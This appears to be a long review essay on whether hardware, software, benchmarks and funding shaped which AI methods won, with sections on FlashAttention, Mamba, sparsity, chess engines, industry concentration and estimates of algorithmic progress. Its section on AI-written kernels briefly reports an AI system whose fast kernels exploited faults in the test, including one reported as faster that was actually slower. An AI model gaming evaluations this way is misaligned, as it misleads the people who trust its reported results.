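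*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention's speed depends on features that differ between generations of GPU, so programmers have rewritten it for each new one to keep its advantage. Specialised chips now also favour some parts of attention over others. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, matrix multiplication has sped up more than the exponentials in the softmax. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that 4-bit numbers widen this gap, because they speed up the two matrix products but not the work between them.

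For several years, the speed of available operations kept researchers away from a better state-space model. Models before Mamba updated their summary of a text by the same rule at every token, which let programmers compute the whole sequence as a convolution. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, explains that earlier designs kept the rule fixed for computational efficiency. Gu and Dao made the rule depend on the token, so that the model could keep important words and ignore the rest. In models with about 350 million parameters, this change reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, from about 10.5 to 8.7.

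Gu and Dao made the flexible version affordable with a scan, a way of computing running totals in parallel. In simplified form, Mamba's update is $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Two such updates in a row can be merged into one:

$$h_t = (a_t a_{t-1})\, h_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

A program can therefore merge neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then merge the results, and so on. *SSM-RDU* (2025) describes a form of the scan that takes $\log_2 N$ rounds, or 10 for a text of 1,024 tokens. Mamba uses a different form, from Guy Blelloch, that does less arithmetic. An LSTM can't use this method because it applies a nonlinear function between steps, so its updates don't merge so easily. Gu and Dao also kept the intermediate results in on-chip memory, as in FlashAttention, and their scan ran up to 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard one in PyTorch.

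The first version of Mamba left the chip's matrix units idle. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the update rule for Mamba-2 so that they could rewrite most of the work as matrix multiplication. This made that part of the model two to eight times as fast as in the first version, but slightly reduced its expressive power. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes the recurrent and matrix forms as two orderings of the same calculation, and says the choice between them depends partly on the hardware.

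Mamba-3 took this further. When a model writes text one token at a time, Mamba's update does only about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved. Lahoti and colleagues changed the update into a small matrix multiplication, which does up to four times as many operations in about the same time because the chip had been idle while data arrived. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points.

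FlashAttention and Mamba show that a slowdown of ten times or more may reflect missing engineering rather than a permanent mismatch between method and hardware. But the engineering took rare skill, as Tri Dao's involvement in both suggests, and fixing Mamba's slowdown also changed the method itself.

### Savings from sparsity

Many weights in a trained network contribute little. Unstructured pruning sets the least useful ones to zero, wherever they occur. If 90% of the weights are zero, a program that skips them needs only a tenth of the multiplications.

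A GPU rarely achieves that saving. Its matrix units process whole blocks of weights, including the zeros, so they can't exploit zeros scattered through a network. A program can skip the zeros by using ordinary arithmetic units, but on an A100 these run at a sixteenth of the speed, so it breaks even only when about 94% of the weights are zero. It also has to store the position of every remaining weight and fetch data from scattered places. In 2020 Trevor Gale and colleagues wrote special kernels for sparse networks that made whole models 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast, far less than the reduction in operations would imply.

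Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips or kernels would correct the bias against sparsity. Nvidia's A100 corrected it only for one regular pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, who developed the pruning method SparseGPT in 2023, found that this pattern made the layers of a 175-billion-parameter model run about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on a GPU, against a theoretical limit of two. On a CPU with suitable software, a smaller model ran about 1.8 times as fast with half its weights removed in no particular pattern, a kind of sparsity that the GPU's matrix units could not exploit.

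Sparsity has succeeded on GPUs when the zeros come in large blocks. Dao and colleagues made FlashAttention two to four times as fast by skipping whole blocks of the attention table. Mixture-of-experts models skip entire sub-networks. For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The weights in use still form dense matrices, which suit the chips.

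### Chess on CPUs and GPUs

Chess is a rare case where two strong programs solve the same problem on very different hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero, runs a large neural network on GPUs. Stockfish runs on CPUs, and in 2020 its developers added a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi.

Nasu's design, called NNUE, takes advantage of how little one move changes the board. The original chess version had 41,024 inputs for each side, one for every combination of the king's square with another piece and its square. Its first layer turned them into 256 numbers. An ordinary matrix multiplication would need about 10.5 million multiplications to do this. But when a knight moves, one input switches off and another on, so Stockfish subtracts 256 stored weights and adds 256 others. It has to recompute one side's numbers from scratch only when a king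 moves.

This suits a CPU, which handles short sequences of dependent steps well. It would be a poor design for a GPU, because 512 additions would leave almost the whole chip idle, and Stockfish's search often needs the score of one position before it can choose the next. Leela's search collects positions into batches to make fuller use of its GPU. Stockfish examines hundreds of times as many positions as Leela does but evaluates each one much more crudely.

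The network designs have diverged as Hooker's account would predict. Leela moved from convolutional networks to transformers, while Stockfish kept its small, quickly updated network. Stockfish has won most finals of the main computer championship since 2020, so the approach suited to GPUs didn't win everywhere. The margin is hard to interpret because there is no obvious way to decide how many CPU cores fairly match one GPU.

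This comparison also supports Sutton's broader claim. On both kinds of chip, learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation based on human chess knowledge, although the chip affected which kind of network replaced it. Stockfish's developers removed the last of their hand-written formula in 2024. The two projects aren't fully independent, however, because Stockfish's developers train its network on GPUs, using positions from Leela's games. NNUE's success on CPUs therefore relied on GPUs during training.

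### Language models on different accelerators

Language models have diverged much less. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and its report on Gemini 2.5 describes them as mixture-of-experts transformers. In 2025, Huawei announced Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model that it had trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. This model is also a mixture-of-experts transformer, and it uses a compressed form of attention introduced by DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on Nvidia GPUs.

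The hardware did influence these models below the level of the overall architecture. US export rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 whose connections to other GPUs were less than half as fast. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processors to manage communication. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Huawei simulated many possible model shapes to find one that ran well on its Ascend chips. For another model, Pangu Pro MoE, its engineers divided the experts into equal groups and made every token use the same number from each, so that no chip would be idle while others finished.

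The transformer's success on Google's TPUs, Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's recent GPUs is weak evidence that it would win on a different kind of machine, because all three rely on units for multiplying matrices. Their makers chose these units because they are efficient. According to Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, Google's TPU delivered 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as earlier hardware. The evidence is weaker still because the companies read each other's papers, and Huawei had good reason to copy a design that DeepSeek had already shown to work.

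Google had its own chips and programming tools from an early stage, and it also settled on the transformer. This counts against a narrower version of the hardware lottery, in which the transformer owes its position to Nvidia and its software in particular.

In their post for SIGARCH, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg see both a benefit and a drawback in everyone using similar hardware. Ideas compete on more equal terms, and each improvement helps everybody. But nobody uses a different kind of chip because the software doesn't support it, and nobody writes the software because nobody uses the chip. They would prefer to make accelerators more programmable, as Nvidia did with GPUs before deep learning needed them.

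### Kernels written by AI

Much of the penalty for unusual methods comes from the expert programming they require, which AI could reduce. Early evidence was mixed. On KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks that researchers mainly at Stanford published in February 2025, the best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. In the same month, Sakana AI announced that its system had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon discovered that some of the kernels relied on faults in the test, and that one kernel reported as much faster was actually slower.

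Later systems did better, and models can evidently now do expert kernel work on real projects. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, had sped up an important matrix kernel for training Gemini by 23% on average and made one version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. By July 2026 an early version of Kimi K3 was doing most of Moonshot AI's kernel optimisation.

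Most of this work has improved popular operations, however, and faster kernels for the leading method put every other method at a greater disadvantage. The net effect on unusual ideas depends on whether their kernels or the leading method's have more room for improvement. Specialists have already brought the main transformer kernels fairly close to the chips' limits, whereas a new operation often starts with no tuned kernel at all. Suppose a new operation runs ten times slower than the established one for this reason. If a model makes the new operation ten times faster and the established one 25% faster, the new operation will be only about 1.25 times slower. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that AI-written kernels should weaken Hooker's software lottery on balance.

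AI-written kernels can't remove the part of the penalty built into the chip, because a method that makes little use of matrix units will still run on the slower units, however good its kernel is. Showing how a method scales would also still require large training runs. But with AI-written kernels, giving an abandoned idea a fair first trial would take much less work, and capsule networks are an obvious candidate. If capsule networks still did badly with well-tuned kernels, that would be better evidence against them than their neglect since 2019.

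## Studies of funding, benchmarks and the narrowing of research

A method can suit the available chips, have well-tuned kernels and still fade because few people work on it. Researchers need grants, jobs and publications, and these depend on how funders, employers and reviewers judge results. Several studies extend Hooker's idea from chips to these institutions. They provide fairly good evidence that AI research has become concentrated, but much weaker evidence that better methods lost as a result.

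### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

A benchmark is a shared test made up of a task, a dataset, a way of scoring and usually a public ranking. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that a method may look better than its rivals because it suits the tests the field happens to use. They checked this by using results from well-known benchmarks to re-rank the models on different selections of tasks.

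One of these benchmarks was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose scores researchers average. Dehghani and colleagues compared 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks and found six different winners. They found almost 60 different rankings of the top three or top five models.

"The Benchmark Lottery" found similar disagreement between individual tasks and overall scores in computer vision, where it compared 32 models on 19 tasks. The rank correlation between a single task and the overall score averaged about 0.60, which means that they ordered roughly 80% of pairs of models the same way. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for transformers that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any individual task the paper lists.

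These figures make the lottery look larger than it probably is. Most of the 55 language models were variants of the transformer, and tiny differences can reorder models that are nearly tied. The analysis counts changes in rank, mostly without accounting for their size. It is good evidence that you can't use a leaderboard to find the best of several similar models, but only weak evidence that a better kind of method lost because of the choice of tasks.

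Rankings on ImageNet have been much more stable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares networks' results on the original test images with their results on newly collected ones. In one comparison, none of the 13 best networks moved by more than one place in the ranking. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), methods that brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset of comparable size with different images.

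Language models' rankings vary more from test to test, but some of that variation comes from unequal preparation. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, but more consistently after the researchers prepared every model for the test it was about to take.

Dehghani and colleagues also argue that the tests a community settles on can favour one kind of model. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching two or more pieces of text. That favours transformers, because attention can compare the words of one text directly with those of another. They checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. They suggest that with other, equally reasonable tasks, researchers might have put more work into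 convolutional networks for language.

They did not test that suggestion. GLUE also cannot explain the transformer's first success, since the transformer beat recurrent networks at translation before GLUE existed.

### How a funder brought in benchmarks

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the field's reliance on benchmarks to DARPA, its main American funder. They used archives, a database of 90,000 papers and interviews with 45 people, including the officials who introduced benchmarking.

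Until the 1980s, DARPA gave a few leading researchers large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. Koch and Peterson quote a history that describes managers judging progress from speakers' body language and perspiration. After expert systems disappointed their buyers in the 1980s, much of the money disappeared.

In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed competitions in which programs would process data they had never seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987, on speech recognition, a decade after DARPA's earlier speech programme had ended. A hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year five more teams took part, and the hidden Markov model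 won clearly. Carnegie Mellon then switched to hidden Markov models and built Sphinx-II.

DARPA judged its contests by accuracy on tasks of military or commercial use but did not choose the method, and the result surprised those involved. Before these contests, a well-connected researcher could keep a weak method going for years. Benchmarks seem to have made institutional luck less important in the choice between rules and learning.

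Benchmarks did not narrow the field immediately either. For about 25 years, several kinds of learning method coexisted, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin. All were reasonably accurate with the data and computers of the time, and each was fashionable for a while.

In Koch and Peterson's view, this variety ended when larger datasets and GPUs let neural networks outperform other methods. Benchmarks then reinforced this advantage, because if reviewers want a record score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method with the current record. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

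A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds a second feedback loop. Because nobody could fully explain how large networks worked, reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except their benchmark scores, so the field relied on benchmarks even more.

Much of this is compatible with the bitter lesson. Koch and Peterson write that deep learning took over because it could benefit more than other methods from additional data and computing, not because of a major intellectual advance. This ability is nearly Sutton's definition of a good method. Unlike Sutton, they also count what the field gave up, such as interpretable models and methods that learn from little data. Even so, they think AI's most dramatic progress came largely because researchers let outsiders set their goals.

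### Why ImageNet changed minds

Neural networks had won contests before AlexNet's victory in 2012. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Those wins had far less effect than AlexNet's.

They think that ImageNet's size made the difference. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the better-established image contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet's contest had about 1.46 million in 1,000 categories. When ImageNet appeared, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs couldn't yet recognise one well. After 2012, many researchers concluded that the way forward was more data and more computation.

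Methods can change rank as data and computation grow, so the amount of each used in a comparison helps decide which method wins. Dotan and Milli's main argument is that anyone who says ImageNet proved deep learning better must therefore have already decided that accuracy matters most and that a method's need for data and computing power should not count against it. Someone who cares about privacy, energy use or preventing a few companies from controlling the technology could reasonably choose a different test.

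Dotan and Milli are right that no contest is neutral between methods with different needs. But the standard wasn't circular here, because ImageNet's creators had not designed it around neural networks, and nobody entered a deep network in its first two contests. Sutton's premise also gives a reason to prefer the test with plentiful compute. If computation keeps getting cheaper, an amount that is expensive today will become ordinary. That reason is weaker for data, because cheaper computation doesn't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. A method that learns from few examples may therefore remain the better choice in parts of medicine.

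ImageNet may also have affected when deep learning was accepted. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, said in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks like it, acceptance might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened. He recalled a lot of stigma around the method, which only striking results on a familiar test could overcome. This is one expert's guess, and the four earlier wins could be evidence for or against it. They show that good results alone were not enough to persuade people, but also that strong results were already accumulating in several places.

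### Whether research has become narrower

Koch and Peterson counted papers at 14 leading conferences from 1993 to 2018, using keywords for five families of methods. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on each of the other families stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing exponentially, the other families' share of papers shrank. This happened mainly because newcomers chose neural networks, although some researchers may also have left the older methods and been replaced.

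Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used a broader measure and got a less clear result. They collected 1.84 million papers from an online archive, picked out those on AI, and had a program sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by a combination of the two.

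The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off around 2017. The second rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different sorting program and an equal number of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and levelling off, with a decline in some versions. Levelling off after a large increase does not yet amount to narrowing.

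Diversity grew while deep learning was taking over, probably because the topics mix methods with applications. One covers recurrent networks, for instance, while others cover advertising clicks and epidemics. If researchers apply a single method to ten new problems, diversity on this measure goes up. Koch and Peterson's count is a better measure of which methods survive, though keywords identify methods only crudely. Neither dataset extends beyond 2020, so both miss the years when language models came to dominate the field.

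Klinger and colleagues also compared papers involving companies with other papers, repeatedly sampling 1,000 from each group. Company research was less diverse on every measure. It focused more on language, vision, recommendation systems and the use of GPUs, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues made 18 estimates of how being a company affects the diversity of an organisation's research, using 188 organisations and allowing for how much each one published. Fifteen of the estimates were negative, but only five were clearly distinguishable from zero, and all five used the same one of the three sets of settings they tried. Their table marks even the weakest estimates as significant at the 10% level, which doesn't fit the other statistics in the table. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie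 Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. Prestigious universities may be responding to the same incentives as companies, or following their lead.

Companies' choices have more influence because others build on them. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding by Klinger and colleagues that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other papers. A few organisations also supply much of the data that other researchers use for tests. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) describes a study of dataset use by Bernard Koch and three co-authors, and reports that datasets from about a dozen institutions account for half or more of the usage.

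### Industry's share of money, people and results

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift towards companies in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in the journal *Science* in 2023:

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
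| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time holding the best result on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Companies' lead over academic researchers was largest in work that depended most on computation. Companies contributed to a minority of conference papers but built nearly all of the largest models, and in 2021 their image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

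Newer data covers the whole workforce instead of only new graduates. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Earnings for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in constant dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. After moving permanently to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed far more patents. Published papers are therefore an increasingly incomplete record of what companies are exploring, and a study like Klinger and colleagues' could miss unusual projects inside those companies.

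The size of the funding gap between government and industry depends on what is counted. Ahmed and colleagues compare $1.5 billion from non-defence US agencies in 2021 with more than $340 billion from industry worldwide, a ratio of over 200. Koch and Peterson compare US government spending of over $6 billion on AI research in 2022 with at least $20 billion by Google, Microsoft and Meta, a ratio of about three. The $340 billion covers many kinds of investment around the world, so the smaller ratio is probably closer to the difference in research budgets.

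This evidence shows who can afford large experiments, but it doesn't show that funding determined which methods won. It fits both explanations. If the bitter lesson is correct, organisations with the most compute should produce the best results, and researchers should want to join them. If funding is a lottery, companies with large data centres should favour methods that need them. AlexNet counts somewhat against the lottery explanation, since a university group built it before most of the corporate money arrived.

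### GPUs and citations

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested whether papers that used more hardware attracted more attention. They studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, after checking its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. They multiplied the number of GPUs by each chip's peak speed and kept the largest set-up each paper mentioned. Only 5,360 papers gave enough detail for this.

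GPU capacity was far more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, allowing for the conference and the size of the team. Papers with ten times as much GPU capacity ranked 3.5 percentage points higher by citations, enough to move a paper from the middle of its group to slightly above it. Adding GPU capacity to the statistical model increased the share of variation in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point. With a different way of ranking citations, the association was about a third as large and could have been zero. The association looks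 larger in raw citation counts, with 61% more expected citations for a tenfold increase in GPU capacity, probably because a few very highly cited papers strongly affect that figure.

This is useful evidence against the idea that a researcher with more GPUs automatically gets more recognition, but it has little bearing on why the field chose neural networks. A paper had to report GPUs to enter the analysis, so work on hand-written grammars done on an ordinary computer would be left out. Each paper was also ranked only against others on its own topic, so the ranks would not show whether computation had drawn the whole field away from syntax and towards language models.

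The study also measures only the hardware that researchers reported, not how long they used it. A team that adapts a company's pretrained model on one GPU benefits from the thousands of chips used to train it, and a team that queries a model over the internet may report no GPUs at all. Chen and colleagues mention this problem. Their result concerns how much extra GPUs help people who mostly work within deep learning already, where good ideas evidently still matter a lot.

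### Finding what works or giving up too early

Defenders of the field's direction answer worries about narrowing by saying that researchers stopped working on other methods because deep learning worked better. In a 2017 prize speech, the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that keeping to weaker methods because they have a better theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

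*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting many of the objections to them, including that they give large companies an advantage. Progress on benchmarks turned out to be real, even though the usual rules of statistics suggest that reusing public test data for years should have made the results unreliable. *Position* (2026), by contrast, argues that the field should judge work by its ideas rather than by small gains on leaderboards, and cites evidence that random variation between training runs can be larger than those gains.

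The defenders' reply is persuasive about the large choices. In speech in 1987 and in vision in 2012, the winning method beat its rivals on a shared test before most researchers adopted it. Lock-in would be a better explanation if researchers had switched first and compared the methods later or never. The reply is less persuasive about choices within deep learning, because many of the careful comparisons between transformers and recurrent or hybrid designs came years after most laboratories had settled on the transformer.

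Even a field that has found the best available method can neglect the others too much. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher does better by improving the leading technology, although everyone would benefit if some kept an alternative alive. Those who do so give up the gains from working on the leading technology, while others get most of the benefit if circumstances change. This is a real risk because people giving up on a method is the most likely route to lock-in, but we can't tell from the model how large the risk is in AI.

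Both explanations predict that rival methods will fade, so counting papers can't distinguish between them. Serious attempts to revive a neglected method would provide better evidence. If the field has found what works, a year of skilled work and a given amount of compute should usually improve a neglected method less than the leading one, but if the field is locked in to the leading method, the same effort should often improve the neglected one more. Researchers would have to list such attempts in advance, because failed revivals mostly go unpublished.

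Funders could also run an experiment. Many countries are setting up public computing centres for researchers, and some will have more qualified applicants than they can serve. If a centre drew lots among them, the winners and losers would differ only by chance. Comparing the two groups would then show whether access to GPUs led researchers to abandon other methods for deep learning, and whether it improved their results on problems they had named in advance.

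## Estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from new methods

Such an experiment would show what GPUs do for individual research groups. For the field as a whole, researchers have estimated how much of the improvement in AI systems over some period came from more compute and how much from better methods. A large share for compute may support Sutton, but a large share for methods would not necessarily count against him, because the methods that mattered most seem to have been worth little without more compute.

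### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure progress from new methods by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method needs 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to reach some level of error and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, the gain is 5. In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Over the same period, chips that doubled in performance every two years would have cut the cost of a given amount of compute only about 11-fold.

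The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted published results for hundreds of models to a scaling law in which the same compute achieves more each year. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Together, these gains were equivalent to a 220-billion-fold increase in compute with 2012 methods. Extra compute accounted for seven of those roughly eleven orders of magnitude, and better methods for the rest.

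The estimate may be wrong because newer models use both newer methods and more compute, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other when fitting historical data. The economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain about tenfold. A single figure of 22,000 is also accurate only if each new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

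### What each invention contributed

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training models. They began with ablations, in which researchers change one component of a system back to an older version and measure the damage. Their starting point was a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
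|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before they enter each part of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotating vectors | Marking them by adding fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function between layers | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Any common schedule for the learning rate | Any other | Under 1.05 |

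These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Multiplying the gains from all the changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes that developers made to the transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern network work best with one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in the older network it came from. Multiplying the improvements reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

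They could not test everything at this size, so they took rough figures for the rest from other work: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the combined factor was about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they made the models larger. To reach a reducible error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The exponents they fitted, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, explain the change. Going from the first error to the second takes about 98 times as much compute for an LSTM but only 27 times as much for a transformer. In the notation of the earlier model, with no hardware penalty, the gain from replacing method A with method B is

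$$f(C) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

where $C$ is the compute that A uses. With these exponents, the power of $C$ is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The later changes to the transformer behaved differently. Undoing four of them together moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so their benefit stayed roughly the same at every size.

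The other change whose value depended on scale corrected how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Two years later a DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla and found that the network and the text should grow in proportion. The older advice wastes little compute on small models but steadily more on larger ones. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, following the newer advice reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for 2023, and more than 40-fold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

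At the 2023 budget, their reconstruction of the whole gain is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The first factor is the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, the second is the Chinchilla correction, and the third covers everything whose benefit didn't depend on scale, including mixtures of experts. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On a log scale, the first two make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. Reaching 22,000 would take a further factor of 6.5, which they suggest could be explained by better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents.

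### How far the extrapolation reaches

The 7.9 and the 29 are measurements, but the 352 is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and took around 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is some 60,000 times larger.

When the curves are extrapolated this far, the estimate depends almost entirely on their exponents. The earlier range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold depends on the curves being right at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and only their slopes being wrong. If the slopes change and the fitted coefficients stay the same, the total can be anything from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. This second test is probably too harsh, because it also changes the errors in the range where Gundlach and colleagues measured them.

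The comparison may also have been unfair to their LSTM. It had a single layer, though one layer did better than two in their tests, and it trained on texts of 128 tokens, with error signals passing back through only 32 of them. But short texts could also have hidden some of the transformer's advantage, since attention helps most when related words are far apart. The models may also have been too small to give reliable exponents. Kaplan and colleagues got the wrong exponents in 2020, which Chinchilla later corrected, partly because their models were small, and those models were considerably larger than the ones compared here.

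Other estimates give some independent support at moderate scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold, and a 2025 study by Jack Sanderson and colleagues found 20- to 50-fold for budgets of around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. An advantage of a few dozen times by 2017 therefore looks fairly secure. An advantage of several hundred times by 2023 is plausible, but nobody has trained a traditional LSTM at that scale to check, and doing so is probably too expensive to attract funding.

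### Progress relative to what

If a method's value grows with compute, there is no single answer to how much progress came from methods. On the figures above, a laboratory that moved from an LSTM with an error of 3.4 to a transformer with an error of 2.5 would have increased its compute only about three and a half times. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 29-fold increase in compute if the two methods are compared at the final error, and a 7.9-fold increase if they are compared at the original error, and both figures are correct.

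The choice of reference model affects estimated rates of progress even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero. All the apparent progress in methods comes from the growth in compute.

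This is good evidence for one part of Sutton's argument. The most important inventions helped systems make better use of more compute, and a researcher with a small budget would have gained little from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the new methods together were worth only about a 20-fold increase in compute, while chips doubling every two years would have improved 32-fold in a decade. This also fits Sutton's remark that researchers plan as if their compute were constant. Someone comparing an LSTM with a transformer on a small budget in 2017 could reasonably have found the difference unexciting.

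It is weaker evidence for Sutton's claim about human knowledge. LSTMs and transformers both learn language from examples, and neither contains grammar rules written by a linguist. Arguably, the LSTM builds in the assumption that text is best read in order through a small memory, and the transformer scaled better because it dropped that assumption, but the comparison wasn't designed to test this explanation. The Chinchilla correction doesn't involve built-in knowledge.

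These results also bear on the hardware lottery. A compute-equivalent gain counts operations, not hours, so it excludes both the speedup from FlashAttention and the time lost when an LSTM leaves most of a GPU idle. Over the range tested, the transformer performed better than the LSTM for the same number of operations. That lead doesn't come directly from its fit with GPUs, which was a separate advantage. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that the original LSTM lost only because of hardware. The results are still compatible with the view that a better recurrent design could have competed if people had worked on one sooner, since the xLSTM later did better per operation than a transformer.

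### What the leading laboratories report

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, the strongest evidence has come from AI companies, which know what they spent but seldom disclose it.

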